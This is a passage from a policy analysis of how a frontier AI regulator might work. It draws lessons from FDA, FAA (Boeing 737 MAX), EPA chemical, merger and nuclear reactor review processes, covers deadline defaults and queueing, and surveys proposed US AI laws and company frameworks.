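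Some analysts think the FDA has recovered, and it appears to be meeting its target dates again. It still has no permanent commissioner. On 1 December 2026, Gardner reported that Sara Brenner would again lead the agency as acting commissioner, and that some analysts now expect no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

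An AI regulator would be at least as exposed to this kind of pressure, because it would review fewer products and each decision would matter more to the White House. Company fees would give it a steadier income than CAISI's. But the FDA negotiates with the drug industry every five years over how to use its fees and reports back on whether it met its deadlines, which AI Now thinks gives companies leverage over their regulator. Each frontier developer would have more leverage than a typical drug company, because only a handful would be paying. Fees also did not protect the FDA from the 2025 cuts, because an administration can dismiss reviewers regardless of who funds them.

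## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In an essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposal in June 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that governments should model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an airliner may carry passengers in the United States. The FAA runs an approval regime, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The officials who approved the Boeing 737 MAX through this process had not fully understood one of its flight-control systems. Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

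### Three certificates

An airliner needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies, once the FAA has audited its quality controls. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer that holds a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate "without further showing".

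The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases, and much of the argument about standards happens before anyone tests the aircraft. The company describes its design, and the FAA sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. The company then plans which tests, analyses or simulations will show compliance with each rule, and the FAA reviews those plans. After that, the company runs the ground and flight tests, while officials inspect prototypes and check the results.

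eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires the company to show that its aircraft meets every applicable rule and to let officials make any inspection or test flight they need. If the existing rules do not cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A company that meets all the requirements is "entitled" to its certificate, unless officials find a feature that makes the aircraft unsafe. That gives officials less discretion than the European Commission has over AI models. The regulations set no deadline for the FAA's decision, and the aircraft cannot enter service until the FAA decides. An application for an airliner lapses after five years, and a company that needs longer may have to meet newer rules. The company can ask a federal appeals court to review an FAA order.

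Certification is easier for a changed design than for a new one. The manufacturer can amend the existing type certificate unless the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, in which case it needs a new certificate. Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the MAX in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's internal watchdog. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967.

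The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, which has been common in newly certified airliners since 1982. Boeing had argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

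### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises outside people and organisations to make findings on its behalf. *Aviation Safety* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted about 13,600 of them, performing 90% of the agency's certification activities. The main benefit was to let FAA staff concentrate on the most safety-critical work, such as new and complex designs.

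GAO's 90% figure combines 18 programmes and includes the doctors who examine pilots, so it does not measure the manufacturer's share of the work on any one airliner. People often misquote it. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, for example, cites it as showing that manufacturers do more than 90% of the certification work on new aircraft and parts.

In 2005 the FAA reorganised the system and gave manufacturers more authority, through units inside the companies. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives acted for the FAA. They had to judge Boeing's designs as the FAA would, while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

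### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

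Boeing mentioned its MCAS software to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The House committee traced this to a concern, recorded in Boeing's internal minutes from June 2013, that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead, and an authorised representative agreed.

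Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. By comparison, Boeing initially paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases in 2015.

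In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said it had no duty to.

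In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff had heard about the change, but the certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training, who needed to know about it, had not, as Courthouse News reported.

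At least two warnings came from the authorised representatives. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, which later occurred in both crashes. Boeing colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but the Department of Transportation's nonpartisan Office of Inspector General supports the report's central finding. The office concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is more worrying than if Boeing had broken the rules, because better enforcement of the same rules might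 not have helped.

### The crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and the pilots counteracted it more than 20 times. The same aircraft had the same problem the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded some of the warnings but not the step that saved the flight, so the next crew didn't know about it.

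The FAA sent pilots instructions on how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA did so later the same day, after identifying similarities between the two crashes. The agency that had certified the MAX, and knew the most about it, was among the last to act. It had some reason to wait, since two crashes can have different causes. But grounding an aircraft for a few days does very little harm compared with another crash, so under the decision rule for blocking a release, a modest suspicion would have been enough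 to justify it.

The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, partly because reviewers kept finding other problems, though many people had expected a quick software update. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps taken before the order was lifted on 18 November 2020, including software audits, simulator sessions with airline crews, a public comment period and a two-hour flight piloted by the head of the FAA. A board of experts who had played no part in the original certification reviewed Boeing's changes. According to Union College, the tasks of such boards include identifying new technologies whose failure could be catastrophic and checking that the right FAA offices took part. A board like that might well have identified the danger of MCAS in 2016.

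### Reform, and a missing set of bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the law forbids companies from pressuring these employees. Congress later extended several provisions and added yearly training for them, according to FAA testimony.

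The law also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two more versions of Boeing's MAX, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, were awaiting certification and were going to miss the deadline. Congress exempted them that month, on the condition that Boeing add other safety features. Both were still uncertified at the end of 2025.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off, but nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. The design was sound, so this was a production failure, which the second and third certificates are supposed to prevent. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. A cap is useful because it puts pressure on the manufacturer while letting airlines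 keep flying the aircraft they have. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many people may use a model while the developer fixes its testing.

The FAA has also adjusted how much it delegates. When the MAX returned to service, the agency issued the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself and inspected each plane in person. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The rule on changed designs has been harder to fix, and in June 2026 the inspector general still listed its 2021 recommendation to update that rule as open.

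### Who pays the evaluator, and whom the evaluator tells

The usual proposal for AI is to have an outside evaluator assess models, and few people propose letting developers' own employees certify them for the government. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer would hire the evaluator itself. An outside firm is more independent than an employee, but it still wants the developer to hire it again. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator, or by paying it from a fund that all developers contribute to.

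The MAX suggests that where an evaluator's findings go matters at least as much as who pays the evaluator. Boeing's authorised representatives were competent enough to spot the single sensor and the repeated activations. Requiring them to send every safety concern to the FAA, including those their colleagues had dismissed, might have done more good than changing who paid them. An AI law could require the same of evaluators. Companies can now often decide which findings to share outside the company, as Anthropic could have done with METR's review of its August risk report.

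The government need not do all the testing itself. American aviation became very safe while the FAA was delegating most of its certification work, and the inspector general credits the agency with an excellent record overall. The House committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing, so moving the work inside the agency would not have removed the company's influence. An AI regulator with a budget close to CAISI's present one would have to rely on outsiders anyway.

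### Small changes to an approved product

Boeing and the FAA treated MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft. An international panel that reviewed the certification recommended assessing every change for its effect on the whole aircraft and its crew. AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft makers do, and CAISI showed with ChatGPT Agent that components can be dangerous together even when each looks harmless separately.

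A regulator that cannot review every update can still require developers to report certain kinds of update. The 2020 law's duty to disclose systems that act without the pilot's command is a good example, because it depends on what a system can do, not on whether the company considers it new. The AI equivalent might cover any change that lets a model take actions it could not take before, or that weakens a safeguard an earlier approval relied on.

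The twelve derivatives also show the risk of comparing each product only with the one before it, as officials may do with AI models under an incremental-risk standard. Requiring a full review every year or two, however small the individual changes, would limit how much change could accumulate between full reviews.

Aircraft manufacturers must also report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred, which is faster than Europe's Code of Practice requires of AI developers. But the 24 hours begin only when the company has made that determination. Boeing knew by August 2017 that a light meant to warn of disagreeing sensors, which was not on the list of critical components, did not work on most MAX aircraft. It delivered about 200 of them before the first crash without telling its customers.

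### Accepting another country's tests

Countries save a lot of work by accepting each other's findings about aircraft. If the United States has an agreement with the country responsible for a design, the FAA may certify an imported aircraft after that country's authority certifies that it has tested the aircraft and that the design meets the requirements. The importer must still supply technical data. In the other direction, the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, and the EU approved it 19 days later.

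An aviation authority that relies on another's findings also inherits its mistakes, as happened with the MAX. After the crashes, foreign regulators wanted to make their own assessments. Brazil, Canada and the EU joined the FAA in evaluating the new pilot training, and the EU did not clear the aircraft until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

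Recognition could be valuable for AI too. If Britain accepted American tests, or the reverse, developers would not have to repeat similar evaluations or give their most sensitive systems to several governments. But the authorities would first need to agree on what to test and how much effort to put into it, and confirm that they were testing the same version with the same safeguards. Even then, each would be wise to keep the right to run its own tests, since one body can miss flaws that another finds. Given the White House's September request about AISI, such an arrangement seems unlikely soon.

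### How far the aviation analogy goes

Amodei wants AI models, "like airplanes", to undergo technical testing and auditing, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that does not meet high standards. He would accept either a government agency "similar to the FAA" or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. These options are less different than they seem, because the FAA already relies heavily on private individuals it authorises. Mark and Scher also find FAA certificates a useful template for approvals before training a model, before publishing its weights and before offering access through an API.

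The analogy with aircraft certification works well for the order of events. A company and a regulator agree on the rules and the tests, the company has to show that its product meets them, and the regulator can later withdraw the product, unless it is an AI model with open weights.

The comparison with aviation works much less well for the standards themselves. Aviation's rules come from a century of accidents. Congress created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and the National Academies list lessons from accident investigations among the influences on the agency's rules. Under long-standing FAA guidance, a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate from how often components fail. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the chance that an AI model helps someone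 build a weapon, and there is no agreement on what chance would be acceptable. Special conditions would not fill the gap, because the FAA has to set them to provide safety equivalent to its existing rules, and AI has no such rules.

Aviation has the same problem when its technology is new. AIN (2026) reported in May that the FAA had still not certified any crewed electric aircraft. Work on standards for electric propulsion had stalled because the transportation secretary had not appointed new members to the responsible committee. Agreed standards also depend on the assumptions behind them. The MAX had a rule about how fast pilots should react, and Boeing had evidence that its own test pilot had reacted too slowly to meet it.

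Time is another difficulty, and a greater one than with drug approval. The FAA took more than five years to certify the MAX, a variant of an aircraft it had known for decades. An AI regulator would have only weeks to review a model and would know far less about what can go wrong.

Holger Mueller of Constellation Research distrusts the proposal for a different reason. He told SiliconANGLE (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'*, 2026) that it looks like a market leader's attempt to freeze the market. The MAX case partly supports this, since Boeing obtained exceptions that a smaller manufacturer might not have been granted. But that is mostly a reason to limit a regulator's discretion to grant exceptions, and testing is still just as necessary.

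The largest difference between aircraft and AI models is how much harm a failure could do before regulators learn from it. The two MAX crashes were visible within minutes, investigators could study the wreckage, and governments grounded the aircraft before a third crash. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could kill far more people before anyone traced the cause. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and that they might then need stricter rules than he proposes.

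## Chemicals, mergers and nuclear reactors, and what happens when a review runs late

An AI regulator with only weeks to review each frontier model will sometimes miss its deadline, so the law has to specify what happens then. American law has used several default rules. For 40 years, a company could start making a new industrial chemical if the government had not acted within 90 days. Companies can merge once a waiting period ends, unless officials persuade a judge to stop them. A nuclear reactor needs a licence, however long the review takes.

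### New chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals such as solvents and flame retardants. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began making a new one. The EPA could restrict the chemical during that time, but if it did nothing, the company could go ahead.

The law gave companies little reason to test their chemicals. They had to hand over any safety data they already had but did not have to produce more. The EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure to it would be substantial, which was hard to show without test data. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, published by the law firm Wiley, lists this limited power to collect data among the old law's main problems. A company with no data could just wait 90 days instead of paying for a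 test whose result might alarm the EPA.

The EPA made a formal finding on the risks of only about 20% of new chemicals under this system, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It dropped the other 80% from review and let them go on sale. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told a Senate committee that staff had taken a quick look at some of these chemicals and felt confident they were safe, but that for others the 90 days ran out before the EPA knew enough to act (Freedhoff (2026), in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*).

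### A finding for every chemical

In 2016 Congress reversed the default by requiring the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before a company can sell it. Congress kept the 90-day deadline, which the EPA can extend by another 90 days, but a chemical now stays off the market if the agency misses the deadline.

The EPA estimates that the change increased its workload about fivefold. Congress does not seem to have expected this. Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the law as a congressional aide, remembers the EPA advising that the changes would simply codify what it already did. She doesn't recall hearing the 20% figure until she worked at the agency.

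A large backlog followed. In January 2026 the American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group, counted 446 new chemicals under review. Of these, 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year. The EPA's total backlog, which also includes requests for exemptions from full review, was 571 on 1 June, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

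Companies cause some of the delay. In April 2025, the EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order for 136 of the 427 pending notices. But the EPA has also fallen behind even as the number of notices it receives fell from 450 in 2017 to 192 in the 2024 fiscal year. Freedhoff says that early in the Biden administration the programme had about half the resources it needed, and that this is still largely true. The part of the EPA that administers the law has since lost about 40 of its roughly 360 staff.

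The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 135 completed reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 165 the year before. It finds it promising that 18 notices the EPA both received and decided in 2025 took less than six months on average. This is weak evidence of faster reviews, because any notice received and decided in the same year took at most a year.

Most companies eventually get permission. Between June 2016 and April 2025, the EPA completed 2,267 notices. It allowed 777 chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions, and companies withdrew another 466 notices. The EPA ordered only 23 chemicals kept off the market, some just until the company supplied more data, and a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders. The reviews changed how companies could make or use many chemicals, but they also delayed harmless ones.

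In a survey by SOCMA (2026), a trade association for chemical manufacturers, 70% of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. Companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, and SOCMA was lobbying for faster reviews, so the true share may well be lower.

Both houses of Congress considered draft reforms in early 2026. The House draft would have made the EPA assign a health assessor within ten days, meet the company within 30 and explain any missed deadline, according to Bergeson & Campbell. E&E News' *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill* (2026) reported that the Senate draft proposed different levels of review for different chemicals but left the deadlines blank. Freedhoff warned that the Senate draft did not make clear whether a company could start selling when the time ran out, as it could under the old default.

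Congress postponed the reforms as the midterm elections approached. It extended the EPA's authority to charge companies fees only until 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Those fees pay for roughly a quarter of the new chemicals programme, so a lapse would probably worsen the backlog.

### Mergers and the need to persuade a judge

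Before 1976, companies often completed a merger before officials could work out whether it would harm competition. Judges were then reluctant to break up the combined company, even if the merger was illegal. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large deals in advance, which in 2025 generally meant those worth more than $126.4 million. As with open-weight releases, officials have to act before a merger happens if they want to prevent the harm.

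The merging companies file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If officials need to know more, they issue a "second request" for documents and data, and the companies must wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. A company that is slow to hand over documents therefore delays its own deal, whereas under the 1976 chemicals law the clock ran even if the company had submitted no test data.

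Once the waiting period ends, the companies may merge unless officials have acted. If the companies won't abandon the deal, officials can stop it only by convincing a federal judge that it may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

Officials examine few deals closely and take very few to court. FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives these figures for the year to September 2025:

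| Stage | Number of deals |
|---|---|
| Companies reported the deal | 2,006 |
| An agency got clearance to investigate | 189 |
| An agency issued a second request | 41 |
| An agency took enforcement action | 18 |
| The action began with a contested lawsuit | 5 |

Two of the 18 enforcement actions concerned deals that companies had not reported under the Act. In the 13 actions that did not begin with a contested lawsuit, companies abandoned four deals, restructured four and reached settlements on five. The prospect of a lawsuit is often enough to change a deal, but it would have little effect if the agencies never won in court.

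In one of the 2025 lawsuits, a judge stopped Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, the only other company running clinical trials of a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition. In another, the FTC failed to stop the investment firm GTCR, which owned a maker of medical device coatings, from buying that maker's main rival. The lawsuit still led GTCR to sell part of its coatings business.

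Reported deals more than doubled from 1,637 in the 2020 fiscal year to 3,520 in 2021, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The share of eligible deals that got one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, and then to 1.6% in 2022. The extra deals may have been mostly harmless, but we would also expect the share to fall if the number of investigations depends on how many investigators the agencies have.

Officials also have to rely on what the companies give them when deciding which deals to investigate. They introduced a longer filing form in February 2025 because they considered the nearly 50-year-old one inadequate, but a federal court struck down the new form a year later, and an appeal is pending. The Justice Department has accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents in its filings, and that case is still in court. AI developers would be similarly tempted to leave out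 bad results if a clean report let them release a model after 30 days.

### Reactors and silence as a refusal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. A company can apply for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for a combined licence that covers both. NRC engineers review the design and the site, a committee of experts advises on safety, and opponents can ask for a hearing. Some hearings have lasted well beyond 12 months, according to Nuclear News' *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026). The company cannot build or run the reactor until the NRC grants permission.

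Reactor reviews have often taken years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took almost four years to license the two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application for its first design, and NRC staff then took about three and a half years to review it. Applicants also pay for the review by the hour. At the NRC's 2026 rate of $337, 50,000 hours of staff time would cost about $17 million.

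President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), blames the NRC for the decline in reactor building. The order notes that companies completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. It also argues that hourly fees reward the agency for taking longer.

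The comparison probably exaggerates the NRC's role. Cheap natural gas made it hard for nuclear plants to compete, and Vogtle's reactors ran years late and billions of dollars over budget after the NRC had licensed them. The argument about fees is also weaker than it looks, because Congress sets the NRC's budget and the fees mostly reimburse the government for it. A stronger explanation for delay is that the public will blame officials for approving a reactor that melts down but will hardly notice if a plant is never built.

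### Reactor reviews since the 2025 order

Congress had already tried to change the NRC's incentives with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the agency to work efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. The act also reduced licensing fees and created prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026).

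The May 2025 order added deadlines of 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one can keep running. The NRC may pause a deadline only if the applicant fails to do its part. The order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can collect. A company whose review runs late may pay less, but the delay doesn't give it a licence, just as a drug stays off the market when the FDA misses a target date.

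The NRC has sped up its reviews. In September 2026 it gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, permission to build a small reactor at Clinch River. The review took 14 months and finished four months early, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). But the NRC had already approved the site in 2019, and the company still needs an operating licence. The agency also took less than 12 months to review whether the Robinson plant could keep running, a record for that type of renewal, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

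New rules probably explain only part of the improvement. The NRC did not propose its main overhaul of reactor licensing until September 2026, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Its new deadlines for contested hearings apply only to proceedings announced on or after 3 December, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). White House pressure and the decision to prioritize new reactors may have mattered more.

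It is too early to know whether faster reviews are missing safety problems, but there are some reasons for concern. The NRC has lost many experienced staff, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that "interns and fellows" would replace the people who had left, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In November the NRC also moved to narrow what its safety advisory committee reviews (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh denies that the agency is rushing.

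### Ten reviews and 25 models

The AI bills proposed in Congress have to address the same problem. An agency might receive 25 frontier models in a year when it can properly review only 10.

If a missed deadline counts as approval, developers release 15 of the 25 models each year without a review. Suppose also that 5% of models are dangerous, or 1.25 a year on average, and that a review catches 90% of the dangerous models it covers. If officials choose ten models at random, they catch an average of 0.45 dangerous models a year, or 36%. If a quick first look lets them include four fifths of the dangerous models in their ten, they catch 0.9, or 72%. The agency can therefore catch twice as many dangerous models with the same staff by choosing well, but it needs good information about all 25 models at the start.

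This default makes the law depend on staffing, so an administration that dislikes the law can weaken it by leaving jobs unfilled, without asking Congress to repeal it. Developers also gain from slowing the review, for example by submitting a thin report or answering questions late. The merger rules reduce this incentive by pausing the deadline until the companies have supplied what officials asked for.

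If a model stays blocked until officials decide, the 15 models left unreviewed each year join a queue. After three years, 45 models are waiting, and a developer that applies then will wait four and a half years if officials take applications in order. Its model will be obsolete long before that. Officials could review the most important models first, but they would then greatly influence which companies succeed. They could also avoid a difficult decision, and the criticism or appeal that might follow, by leaving an application in the queue.

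Hiring enough staff for 25 reviews a year would not solve the problem, because models do not arrive at regular intervals. In a simple queueing model, with one review team, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average time from application to decision is

1 / (μ − λ) years,

where μ is the number of reviews the agency can do in a year and λ is the number of applications it receives. With 25 applications, the agency needs capacity for about 37 reviews a year to reach an average of 30 days. To decide 90% of applications within 30 days, it needs capacity for about 53, more than twice the number it receives. A real agency would have several teams and could plan for some launches, so these figures are rough. But a regulator with short deadlines clearly needs spare staff, who may look like a waste of money in quiet months.

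Requiring the agency to go to court puts more pressure on its staff. If one court case takes as much staff time as three reviews, the agency can review only seven models that year, including the one in court, and 18 go unreviewed. The agency will therefore tend to settle, or to sue only when its evidence is very strong.

The standard of proof can also make it impossible to block a model that is probably safe but could cause a catastrophe. Under the decision rule for blocking, a 2% chance that a model is dangerous can justify blocking it, but a judge who had to find that it was more likely than not to be dangerous would let the developer release it. Freedhoff saw a similar problem in the Senate's chemicals draft, which would require the EPA to find that a chemical was "more likely than not" to present an unreasonable risk. The EPA might need more data to make that finding but have to make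 the finding before it could get the data. An AI law could avoid part of this problem by having the judge decide whether the chance of catastrophe exceeds a stated level, such as 1%.

Making officials go to court also protects developers from abuse, because the officials have to show their evidence to someone outside the administration. Lutnick did not have to do that before he restricted Fable 5. A law could still let officials block a model immediately in an emergency, as long as only a judge could extend the order beyond two weeks.

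Congress chose another remedy for late decisions on construction and energy projects. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which it passed on 1 December 2026, lets applicants sue an agency that misses a deadline, according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*. A judge can order the agency to comply, but the applicant does not automatically get a permit. A similar rule would make it harder for an AI agency to avoid a decision by doing nothing, but it would be less useful to a developer whose model might be out of date before the judge ruled.

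A better default for models on a developer's servers might be a limited release. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could offer the model to vetted partners but would have to wait for a decision before opening it to the public. The developer would get some revenue, defenders would get early access, and officials could still stop a wider release. This would not work for open weights, because a partner could leak them. For those models, a missed deadline should count as a refusal, and the agency needs enough staff to make a decision.

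## Proposed American laws on access and blocking

Members of Congress have proposed many laws on testing frontier models or stopping their release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also written proposals. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. The proposals range from only giving officials information to banning some models outright. Several in between would require a developer to submit its model for review but allow it to release the model if the review ran late.

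### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which is already in force, makes developers of highly capable models publish their safety policies, report incidents within 15 days and share some internal assessments in confidence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but it cannot block a model. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for the worst harms and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

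New York came closer to a power to block. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's, and she signed the act that December only after legislators had agreed to drop the ban. The ban would also have been hard to comply with, because developers had no agreed way to tell which risks were unreasonable. They would have had to guess, and a court might have ruled much later that they had guessed wrong.

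Illinois legislators passed a third frontier safety law, SB 315, shortly before the first large federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Access without a power to block

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the access that is voluntary under the June executive order. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

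If the NSA found a danger, its director could only share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. An unfinished review would not delay the release. The NSA could still use the three weeks to warn power companies or hospitals about the danger. But the government would then hold a copy of every frontier model's weights, which adds another place they could be stolen from.

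OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in early June, is similar but relies on a civilian agency, CAISI, which would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would copy the main requirements of the three state laws into federal law and then override the states.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She has three main objections:

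- The evaluation is only as good as CAISI's capacity, because a developer can ignore an agency that finishes late.
- Nobody has agreed how to measure some of the risks, such as loss of control or AI systems improving themselves. The blueprint would have CAISI work out the methods later, together with the companies it is measuring. It also never defines "severe risk", on which several of its rules depend.
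- Congress could override state law quickly, but building a federal system takes years. In the meantime, developers might be subject to neither.

OpenAI would also leave developers open to lawsuits over severe harms, which could give them a reason to act on a bad result. Khan points out that the blueprint states this only as a principle and leaves all the detail to others. Her first objection seems the most damaging, because CAISI has so little money that it would probably miss many deadlines.

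Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have put CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI would have evaluated models and written voluntary standards. Licensed outside bodies would have audited the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The 269-page draft also covered AI education, fraud and government surveys. In July they introduced a much narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

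### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) offers Congress a menu. An agency could act against a developer in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and outside evaluation.
2. Its evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

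The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models it had already released. These remedies would mostly come after a release, so a developer could release a dangerous model and lose permission only for the next one. That would help little if the developer had already published the dangerous model's weights.

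Congress could add safeguards against misuse of the power to block a model. One would require the agency to sue instead of acting directly, with temporary orders for emergencies. Another would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This second safeguard goes too far, because the agency could do nothing if CAISI found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed. CAISI has previously caught flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the developer had underestimated.

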